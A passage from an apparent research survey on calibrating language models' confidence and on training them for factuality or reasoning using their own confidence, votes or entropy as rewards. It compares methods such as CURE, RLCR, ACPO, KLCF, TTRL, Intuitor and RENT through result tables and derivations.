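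Liu and Wang tested Llama-3.1-8B on FactBench, a set of prompts reflecting what people ask chatbots, and on biographies. The results after each step were:

| Step | ECE, FactBench | AUROC, FactBench | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.162 | 0.541 | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Stage 1, imitation | 0.137 | 0.563 | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Stage 1, GRPO | 0.157 | 0.605 | 0.438 | 0.618 |
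| Stage 2 | 0.159 | 0.648 | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Stage 3 | 0.136 | 0.667 | 0.189 | 0.676 |

On FactBench, accuracy rose from 78.1% after stage 1 to 82.5% after stage 2 and 84.4% after stage 3. AUROC rose from 0.541 for the original model to 0.667 for CURE, but the original model's confidence scores come from token probabilities, while CURE's are stated as numbers. The AUROC of 0.563 after stage 1 might be a fairer baseline for stated confidence.

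The final scores are better for ranking claims than for telling a reader how likely each one is to be true. With 84.4% of claims correct, giving every claim a confidence of 0.844 would produce a Brier score of about 0.132, and CURE's was worse, at 0.195. Some true claims must therefore have had very low confidence, or some false ones very high confidence. The training targets may be partly responsible, because the larger model moves confidence close to the label. If a model can't distinguish among claims of which 70% are true, 0.7 is the right confidence for all of them, but none of the supported or unsupported claims would have 0.7 as its target.

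Biographies were an exception to the improvement in calibration. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189, and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. The table shows that most of the deterioration occurred in stage 1 and that stage 2 reversed only part of it. Liu and Wang explain that the original model gave uniformly low confidence, which happened to match its low accuracy. This could account for its low ECE but not for its AUROC, since uniform scores can't separate true claims from false ones. AUROC may have fallen because CURE stopped making the most obviously doubtful claims, and the remaining ones were harder to tell apart.

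With a second model, Qwen3-4B, AUROC on biographies rose from 0.513 to 0.672 instead of dropping. The accuracy gains don't seem to come simply from making fewer claims, because CURE's recall remained competitive with the original model's on a test with lists of expected facts. But Liu and Wang didn't compare CURE with the consistency score, which had an AUROC of about 0.8 on biographies in earlier studies that used different labels.

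### Why one combined reward worked less well

RLCR trains correctness and calibration together, so an obvious simplification of CURE would be to do the same for every claim. Liu and Wang tried this after stage 1, with the reward

$$\sum_k\left[z_k+1-(z_k-p_k)^2-\epsilon\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. Accuracy reached 83.9%, almost as high as with the three stages, but the AUROC never exceeded 0.621. In the standard version, about 95% of stated confidences were above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true.

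The scoring rule's expected value is still highest at the true probability, but training pushes the model only weakly toward it. As the model improves, most of its claims become true, so high confidence is usually rewarded. If 84% of claims are true, stating 0.95 for all of them lowers the expected reward by only 0.012 points per claim compared with stating 0.84, while turning one false claim into a true one adds a full point before any calibration reward. Giving more weight to false claims in the Brier term helped only a little.

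GRPO adds to the problem because it compares whole responses. Suppose one response makes eight true claims at a confidence of 0.9 and two false ones at 0.3. Another makes nine true claims and one false one, all at 0.95. Leaving out the fixed penalties, which are equal, the first earns 17.74 points and the second 18.08. GRPO therefore makes everything in the second response more likely, including the 0.95 beside the false claim. The first response has much better confidence scores, but that advantage is worth fewer points than one extra true claim.

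DPO avoids this comparison because its two responses contain the same claims and differ only in the confidences and the reasoning about them, so neither can be preferred for making more true claims. Using DPO raised the AUROC to 0.648 before stage 3. Using GRPO for calibration alone gave only 0.602, so separating the goals wasn't enough by itself. The DPO version also used reasoning rewritten by the 70-billion-parameter model, so the gain may not come entirely from the change of algorithm.

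### How far learned calibration carries

A model that has learned to grade itself on one subject may do so badly on another. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other questions. This was still about half the untrained model's error, but Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new subjects is often high. They also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

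Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, made a harder test. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems and then asked it factual questions. Besides RLCR, they tested DCPO, which trains the same model for both goals but applies separate signals to the answer and the confidence number:

| Confidence score | ECE, mathematics | ECE, facts | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, facts |
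|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 0.139 | 0.483 | 0.831 | 0.624 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.904 | 0.739 |

RLCR's accuracy fell from 53.9% on mathematics to 31.2% on factual questions, but its average confidence rose slightly, from 59.7% to 61.9%. The model had learned to report confidence roughly matching its overall accuracy on mathematics, and it did not adjust that confidence for factual questions.

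Ni and colleagues had more success training a small separate network on the same labelled answers, with the model's internal activations as input. One version had an ECE of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.104 on facts. Another had the lowest ECE on mathematics, 0.096, and an AUROC of 0.726 on facts. This suggests that the activations contain information about the model's factual errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. But the method requires access to those activations, and it doesn't improve the model's stated confidence.

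The same study found that RLCR and DCPO lowered accuracy on mathematics by 9.9 and 5.0 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss with RLCR, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which introduced DCPO, reports equal or better accuracy for several models. The loss in accuracy may depend on the model and the training settings, but nobody has explained why the results differ.

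Calibration carries over better between similar subjects. LoVeC, trained on WildHallu, stayed well calibrated on biographies. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) fitted on TriviaQA a method for conversations and found only a marginal loss on science questions. Rewarding Doubt, also trained on TriviaQA, cut ECE on medical exam questions from 0.448 to 0.115. On everyday-knowledge questions, its ECE stayed about the same (from 0.282 to 0.293), although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, improved calibration on new questions but left noticeable errors.

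### What the training labels leave to self-grading

All of these methods use correctness labels from outside the model. RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and CARE check answers against reference answers, CURE relies on VeriScore's web searches, and LoVeC's checker uses retrieved evidence even when it is a copy of the model. After training, the model can grade new claims without another search, so one set of labels may save many later checks. But this doesn't show that the model could have learned to grade itself without those labels.

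Labels might be less necessary if the pretrained model already contained information about which of its claims were doubtful and only had to learn to express it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports the first part of this idea, finding a weak confidence signal inside the pretrained model. It also reports that training, which still used labels, makes this signal clearer in the model's stated confidence, so that most errors come with low confidence.

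Labels are also needed to check whether the training still works. The model that Ni and colleagues trained with RLCR stated about the same confidence on factual questions as on mathematics, but on the factual questions its confidence was twice its accuracy. They could detect this only by comparing its answers with the reference answers.

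## Training on self-assessed facts instead of labels

Several research groups have tried to make long answers more accurate without checking claims against an outside source. They have the model grade its own claims and use the grades to choose which of its answers DPO treats as preferred, so only the order of the grades matters.

### The recipe

The methods differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

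1. Sample several long answers to one prompt, such as a request for a biography.
2. Split each answer into atomic claims, usually with another language model.
3. Give each claim a confidence $c_k$ taken from the model, such as P(True) or agreement between samples.
4. Average the confidence over the $K$ claims in the answer $y$:

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k$$

5. Pair up the answers to each prompt and prefer the one with the higher average.
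6. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

Suppose a model wrongly believes that Mary I's reign began in July 1554, and it writes three short answers about her:

| Claim | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry VIII was her father | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Catherine of Aragon was her mother | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Her reign began in July 1553 (true) | 0.30 | | |
| Her reign began in July 1554 (false) | | 0.70 | |
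| Average confidence | 0.717 | 0.850 | 0.925 |
| Share of true claims | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Answer A is entirely correct but loses to B, so DPO makes the wrong date more likely relative to the right one.

Answer C scores higher than both because it leaves out the date. Omitting any claim with below-average confidence raises an answer's average, even if the claim is true. After training, a higher share of true claims can therefore mean that the model makes fewer mistakes or just that it makes fewer claims. Counting the correct and incorrect claims helps distinguish the two.

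### Confidence and Wikipedia in the same pipeline

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made the best early comparison in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They used the same training method twice, once with the model's own confidence and once with FActScore labels, which come from checking claims against Wikipedia. Llama-1-7B wrote ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions, which gave about 13,000 pairs of responses for each task. They tested on 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions.

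For the confidence score, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. A program grouped matching answers, and the share in the largest group became the claim's confidence. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per response:

| Model | Preferences from | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medicine, correct | Medicine, incorrect |
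|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Before DPO | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-1 | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-1 | Confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 | Before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2 | Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2 | Confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

In biographies, training on the model's own confidence removed about as many errors as training with Wikipedia. The share of correct claims rose from 57% to 78% for Llama-1 and from 70% to 85% for Llama-2, compared with 81% and 90% with Wikipedia. But the confidence-trained models also made fewer correct claims. Llama-1 made 12.4 fewer claims per biography, and about three quarters of that reduction (9.2 claims) was in incorrect claims, which made up only 47% of its original output. Models trained with Wikipedia made fewer errors and more correct claims. Llama-2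 made the same number of errors with both methods, but 50% more correct claims with Wikipedia.

Training on the model's own confidence helped less in medicine. Llama-1 made more correct claims but also more incorrect ones, and its accuracy only rose from 63% to 64%. Llama-2's accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 78% when Wikipedia was used to check the claims for training.

Tian and colleagues also trained Llama-2-Chat, which had already gone through RLHF. With confidence as the training signal, correct claims per biography rose from 19.0 to 20.9 and incorrect ones fell from 6.4 to 4.8, so saying less doesn't explain this gain. On medical questions, the model's accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

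The confidence score measures how consistently the model answers a question and ignores whether the claim agrees with those answers. If a biography gives 1554 but 18 of the 20 new answers are 1553, the false date gets 0.9, the same score the true date would get. The score can therefore only favour biographies that stick to matters on which the model answers consistently, whether or not their dates are right. This may explain some of the lost detail. All the samples also came from Llama-1, so Llama-2 learned from an older model's confidence and not its own.

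The comparison somewhat favours training on Wikipedia-based preferences, because FActScore supplied both their training signal and the test results. Human graders confirmed that this training raised Llama-1's accuracy on biographies from 58% to 85%, but they didn't grade the confidence-trained version.

Tian and colleagues found that both kinds of training made the writing plainer and somewhat terser. Their sample texts show that errors remained after training. Before DPO, Llama-1 wrote that the businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai. After confidence training, it correctly gave Aden, but it dated Greta Gerwig's film *Lady Bird* to 2012 instead of 2017.

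### A self-grader trained on labels

P(True) does take the claim into account, because the model sees it when giving its verdict. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2024) sampled 30 biographies per person, averaged P(True) over the claims in each, and used the highest-scoring 30% or 50% as preferred responses for DPO.

They also trained a better self-grader, and this step did use correctness labels. The model answered 82,362 questions, drawn from Wikipedia and a collection of reasoning tests, 30 times each. A program compared every answer with a reference answer and labelled it true or false, which produced almost 2.5 million examples. The model then learned to predict these labels. None of them came from the biographies, so the paper's claim to have used no labelled data from the task itself is fair.

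Zhang and colleagues tested on 100 people and included their own rerun of Tian and colleagues' confidence method:

| Model | Preferences from | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | No training | 7.7 | 16.9 | 30.7% |
| Llama-1 | Tian and colleagues' confidence score | 11.0 | 21.3 | 30.9% |
| Llama-1 | P(True) | 6.2 | 13.2 | 31.3% |
| Llama-1 | P(True), trained grader | 8.5 | 13.5 | 38.3% |
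| Llama-2 | No training | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5% |
| Llama-2 | Tian and colleagues' confidence score | 12.6 | 16.2 | 42.7% |
| Llama-2 | P(True) | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7% |
| Llama-2 | P(True), trained grader | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5% |

Without the extra grader training, P(True) raised the two models' FActScores by only 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points. Llama-1 made 19% fewer correct claims and 22% fewer incorrect ones, so it mostly wrote less. With the trained grader, the gains were 7.6 and 6.0 points, and both models made more correct claims than before, though Llama-2 also made more incorrect ones. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore depended on labels.

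The rerun of Tian and colleagues' method did much worse than the original and made the biographies longer instead of shorter. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the rerun used far fewer training prompts, with only 50 people in its training set.

Plain P(True) may have helped so little because it was weak at telling true claims from false ones. When Llama-2 judged proposed answers to multiple-choice questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.80 on everyday knowledge but only 0.60 on MMLU, 0.53 on medical exams and 0.51 on TruthfulQA. Grader training raised these figures to 0.85, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.59. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well either grader separated true from false claims in biographies.

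### Agreement across samples

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, removed the outside language model as well. Their method, ACPO, treats each sentence as a single fact, which avoids the need for GPT-3.5 to extract claims. It samples 30 answers, and a small program groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer's score is

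$$\text{score}=\text{sentences with a match}-\text{sentences without a match}$$

DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring of the 30 answers over the lowest-scoring one. Because the score is a sum and not an average, an answer can gain points by adding sentences that also appear in other answers. A match requires a group of only two sentences, so a mistake that appears in two of the 30 answers adds as much to the score as a fact that appears in all of them.

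The researchers trained two models on LongFact and compared ACPO with FactAlign, a method that uses correctness labels:

| Model | Training | Accuracy, LongFact | Claims, LongFact | Accuracy, biographies | Claims, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 79.8% | 121 | 55.9% | 61 |
| Llama-3-8B | FactAlign | 83.3% | 120 | 57.1% | 57 |
| Llama-3-8B | ACPO | 82.1% | 144 | 58.0% | 68 |
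| Phi-3-mini | None | 78.0% | 90 | 41.7% | 88 |
| Phi-3-mini | FactAlign | 81.2% | 114 | 47.1% | 101 |
| Phi-3-mini | ACPO | 84.6% | 71 | 51.8% | 67 |

After ACPO, Llama-3's biographies contained more claims, while Phi-3's contained fewer. Multiplying accuracy by the number of claims gives about 39 correct claims in each Llama-3 biography, up from 34, and 29 incorrect ones, up from 27. For Phi-3, correct claims fell from 37 to 35, and incorrect ones fell from 52 to 32. Chen and colleagues explain that Phi-3's samples were less consistent with each other, so its shorter answers received fewer penalties and were preferred more often.

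Phi-3's improvement depended on which sentences it wrote as well as how many. When the researchers simply preferred the shortest response, the number of claims per biography fell to 11, but accuracy was only 42.8%. When they removed the penalty for unmatched sentences, Phi-3 produced 100 claims per biography with 46.9% accuracy.

ACPO beat FactAlign in three of the four comparisons, and its average lead across all four was 1.95 percentage points. This lead may reflect problems with FactAlign more than problems with labels in general. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with FactAlign in its original setup, the model's score fell slightly, although the version released by FactAlign's developers improved on its starting model.

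### Higher precision at the cost of recall

A model that says less can look better on accuracy and still be much less useful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, measured recall as well as precision. They compared their own method, KLCF, with training on P(True) and with Intuitor, a label-free method that rewards a model for confidence in its own output. They started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B and from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a version of it that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Two of their tests were LongFact and LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. GPT-4.1 also compared the trained models' LongFact answers with those of the starting models:

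| Starting model and reward | Precision, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | Precision, LongWiki | Recall, LongWiki | Preferred by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.435 | 0.661 | |
| + P(True) | 0.718 | 0.232 | 0.567 | 0.498 | 8.6% |
| + FActScore | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.473 | 0.532 | 54.7% |
| + KLCF | 0.704 | 0.776 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.760 | 0.403 | 0.532 | 0.503 | |
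| + Intuitor | 0.774 | 0.397 | 0.580 | 0.505 | 41.5% |
| + FActScore | 0.780 | 0.406 | 0.647 | 0.472 | 29.6% |
| + KLCF | 0.783 | 0.668 | 0.597 | 0.663 | 79.3% |

P(True) raised precision on LongFact by three points but cut recall by more than half. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 64, so the average answer went from about 39 supported claims to about 15. Dividing these counts by precision gives roughly 57 total claims before training and 21 after. About 33% of the lost claims were unsupported, compared with 32% of the original claims, so the model dropped claims almost regardless of whether they were supported. The same calculation gives a better result on LongWiki, where 75% of the lost claims were unsupported, compared with 57% of the original claims.

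Intuitor improved precision slightly and left recall almost unchanged. With the FActScore reward, the same starting model reached higher precision on LongWiki, but its recall fell. So correctness labels don't prevent a model from saying less if the reward measures only accuracy.

KLCF did best overall, but it also uses labels. Before training, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from the base model and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to compare the claims with Wikipedia. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this produced about 552,000 supported claims, 26,000 refuted ones and 115,000 without enough evidence. They describe the reward as coming entirely from the base model's internal knowledge and needing no searches during training, which is true only because they did this checking beforehand.

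The claims judged supported go into a checklist for each question, and the model is rewarded for covering the items without contradicting them. A separate reward model, trained on both the supported and refuted claims, scores every claim in a new answer. The total also includes smaller rewards for general quality, format and length.

The checklist seems to protect recall. When Li and colleagues used only the reward model for factual accuracy, precision on LongWiki rose to 0.724, but recall fell to 0.369. With only the checklist, recall was 0.678 and precision was 0.424, slightly below the starting model's precision of 0.435.

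Training the separate reward model on labels improved accuracy surprisingly little. It scored 83.5% on a balanced test of 3,000 claims, compared with 81.0% for the pretrained model with a few examples in the prompt. So the pretrained model could already judge claims like its own fairly well. The worse results with P(True) may come largely from a reward that included no credit for coverage.

Claim counts and recall can't show whether a model has become vaguer, because "Mary was born in the sixteenth century" and "Mary was born on 18 February 1516" each count as one correct claim. Li and colleagues came closest to testing for vagueness when they had GPT-4.1 compare answers on comprehensiveness as well as accuracy. These comparisons can't separate vagueness from missing facts, but they do show how much less useful answers can become even when precision rises.

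### What later work changed

Later research has mostly combined confidence with other information or replaced it. Liu and Wang's method, CURE, trains claim-level confidence on outside verdicts. *FAITH* (2026) bases a model's reward on both its uncertainty and the correctness of its answer. When Amatya and colleagues reran FAITH's reinforcement learning stage, precision rose by an average of 0.33 percentage points, compared with 1.20 in the original. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) still uses no correctness labels but takes its reward from a model of a different family, on the grounds that rewards from a model's own outputs reinforce any error its samples agree on.

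*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) used correctness labels and at first rewarded only precision. Precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant. With an added reward for relevance, precision still rose by 23.1 points, the number of supported claims rose by 23%, and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. A similar reward might help confidence-based training, although a person or model would still have to judge relevance.

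Even with labels, the basic recipe may not help newer models. Amatya and colleagues applied FLAME, which works much like the Wikipedia version of Tian and colleagues' method, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. Precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 33.8%, and supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.6 per response. Across the five label-based methods they tested, almost no gain over the untrained model was statistically significant. They trained each method only once, with small adapters and reduced budgets, so longer training might do better. They didn't test confidence-based preferences, but confidence is unlikely to work as a substitute for labels where the labels themselves don't help.

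### Calibration after training

None of the four main studies measured whether the model was still calibrated after training on its own preferences. Zhang and colleagues plotted their grader's calibration on multiple-choice questions and found that training on labels reduced its overconfidence, but they did not test the model that DPO produced. Chen and colleagues call Phi-3 less calibrated than Llama-3 because its samples agree less often, but agreement between samples measures consistency, not whether confidence matches accuracy.

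This gap matters if developers want to repeat the process, because the trained model would then grade the next set of answers. Chen and colleagues tried a second round with Phi-3 and recorded both its consistency score and its accuracy on biographies:

| Version of Phi-3 | Consistency score | Accuracy | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −5.61 | 42.9% | 85 |
| After one round | 1.27 | 51.8% | 67 |
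| After two rounds | 2.30 | 48.2% | 81 |

In the first round, consistency and accuracy rose together. In the second, consistency rose again but accuracy fell, because each biography gained about four correct claims and nine incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the first round had already gone through the training data 25 times. Sharpening could produce the same pattern, because a model that repeats its errors more often gets a higher consistency score.

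## Reasoning models trained on their own confidence

Most experiments that use a model's confidence as its only training reward are on math problems, and they grade each response's final answer rather than its separate claims. They are still relevant to self-grading because researchers know the true answers. They can train one copy of a model on its own confidence and another on the true answers, then measure how much removing the labels hurts performance. This comparison is less clean when a model trains on its own assessments of facts, because the labels for biographies contain errors.

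### How confidence becomes a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use a majority vote. The model answers each question many times, and the most frequent answer, $\hat a$, takes the place of the true one, even if fewer than half of the responses agree on it. A response $y$ with the final answer $a(y)$ then earns

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(y)=\hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

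Other rewards use token probabilities and need no vote. Let $p_t$ be the model's probability distribution over the next token at step $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, and let $V$ be its vocabulary. For Intuitor, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty. This is the average distance between $p_t$ and the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability. The distance measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

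$$r(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{T\,\lvert V\rvert}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\bigl(\lvert V\rvert\,p_t(v)\bigr)$$

RENT, the method of Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards low entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the reward is the average entropy with its sign reversed:

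$$r(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.43 and entropy is 0.94. If it gives them 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, self-certainty rises to 2.08 and entropy falls to 0.17. Both rewards favour the second distribution, whichever token is right.

A simpler reward is the probability of the whole response, $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$. A variant is the average log-probability per token, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\log p_t(y_t)$.

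### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions, without the answers, then scored them on the same questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems. Its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. On MATH-500, training on votes did almost as well as training on the true answers.

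At the start, the vote was right on only 37% of the AIME problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". For example, 5 of 32 responses might share the wrong answer that wins the vote, while 2 are right and 25 give other wrong answers. Those 25 correctly earn zero, so 78% of the rewards are right, even though all five rewarded responses are wrong and the two right ones earn nothing. The model's starting accuracy was about 13%, so giving every response zero would also have been correct about 87% of the time. The 92% is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the votes.

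Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems and tested on different ones. They compared self-certainty with true answers and with votes, using GRPO throughout. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on two mathematics tests and two programming tests was:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
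| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The vote barely lowered accuracy on mathematics, and self-certainty did best on programming. Training on self-certainty raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%. The model produced repetitive text before training, so it probably learned to write coherent solutions using skills it already had, rather than learning school mathematics from its own confidence.

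Prabhudesai and colleagues checked whether their gains came only from putting answers in the required format. Over five tests, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 50.2% before training and 57.7% with RENT. A reward for correct formatting alone gave 52.8%, and so did random rewards. So about a third of the gain didn't require rewarding confidence. RENT also did better on average than their versions of TTRL (55.9%) and Intuitor (55.5%), but its lead over TTRL came entirely from the 30 AIME problems. Without them, the averages were 65.4% for RENT and 65.6% for TTRL.

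### Why voting settles on the first winner

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the gains and the later failures to sharpening. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program normally checks the answers.) The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training on votes leads a model to always give its initial majority answer.

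The proof starts from a common training objective, which subtracts a penalty with weight $\beta$ for moving away from the current model $\pi_k$:

$$\text{expected reward}-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_k)$$

At the best new model $\pi$, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This means that $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}$ has the same value for every response, which gives

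$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Responses with the winning answer have a reward of 1, so their probability grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before all probabilities shrink to sum to 1 again. If the winning answer has a share $p$ of the probability, its new share $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by the same number. Suppose a model answers 12 to a problem 60% of the time, 15 in 30% of cases and 18 in 10%. With $\beta=1$, the factor is 2.72, and the odds of 12 go from 1.5 to 4.08 and then to 11.08:

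| Answer | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 80.3% | 91.7% |
| 15 | 30% | 14.8% | 6.2% |
| 18 | 10% | 4.9% | 2.1% |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 92% if 12 is the correct answer, but falls from 30% to 6% if 15 is correct. The updates are the same in both cases because they are calculated without using the correct answer.

A real training step covers only part of the distance to the full update. If it covers a tenth, the first step raises the share from 60% to 62%. The proof assumes that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance and that the same answer wins every vote. Under these assumptions, the share approaches 100%, and the remaining gap eventually shrinks by a roughly constant proportion at each step. With full updates and $\beta=1$, each step eventually shrinks the gap to about 37% of its previous size.

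He and colleagues tested the assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. Over 50 steps, the winning answer's share of the vote rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%, and the winner never changed. Their main experiments used only eight responses per vote, so the winner could change more easily when its lead was narrow.

The derivation also measures the penalty from the latest model, which changes at every step. A penalty measured from the original model would stop the share at 80.3% in the example, but with the much smaller $\beta$ of 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues used, this limit would be almost exactly 100%. The default runs by He and colleagues had no penalty, so the theorem describes the direction of their training better than its speed.

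The full proof covers only majority voting. For rewards that rise with the model's own probability, He and colleagues sketch a similar argument. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because an improbable response can also contain steps where the model strongly favours one token.

### Accuracy rises and then falls

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the responses agreed with the vote increasingly often, but the rewards became less accurate and test scores fell.

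Changing the training settings mostly changed when the model collapsed. With 32 responses per vote, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. More responses make the vote a better estimate of the answer the model gives most often, so training pushes the model harder towards that answer. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

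They report the same rise and fall for all five rewards described above, but the failures took different forms:

- **Majority vote and self-certainty** declined gradually, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
- **Sequence probability** led to very short responses. Every extra token lowers the product, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning.
- **Token entropy and average log-probability** led to repetition. If a response of 100 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 900 repeated tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly brings the average to about −0.05.

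Self-certainty is the least clear case. In some of He and colleagues' additional runs it neither collapsed nor improved much, which doesn't fit well with their conclusion that every method eventually fails. But later results support that conclusion. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Intuitor, and in both runs self-certainty rose while accuracy on validation problems fell to zero.

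### Gains on other problems

To see what training changes on a single question, He and colleagues trained the same starting model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct.

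Training on one problem can still help with another. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, again one at a time, for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But both had already improved when the model trained on them directly, so He and colleagues had picked cases in which sharpening was likely to help.

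A larger test used 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps every vote was wrong, yet scores had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another competition test. The model can't have improved by learning correct solutions from the votes. *No Free Lunch* (2025), which He et al. cite, attributes early gains from such rewards to better output formatting. Results from Zuo et al. suggest a similar cause. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, their training shortened the average response of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so some of the accuracy gain may have come from solutions no longer being cut off.

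Whether training collapsed also depended on the number of problems. Over 600 steps, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Repeated runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems supported this pattern. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. GRPO may also contribute to the difference, because it compares responses to the same question. Once all eight responses agree, they earn the same reward and the question no longer changes the model. With 32 problems, training reached that point quickly.

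This makes test-time training the most promising use of votes, since it often involves few questions. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, then stayed stable. Training on all of DAPO-17k with the same batch size again made accuracy rise and then fall.

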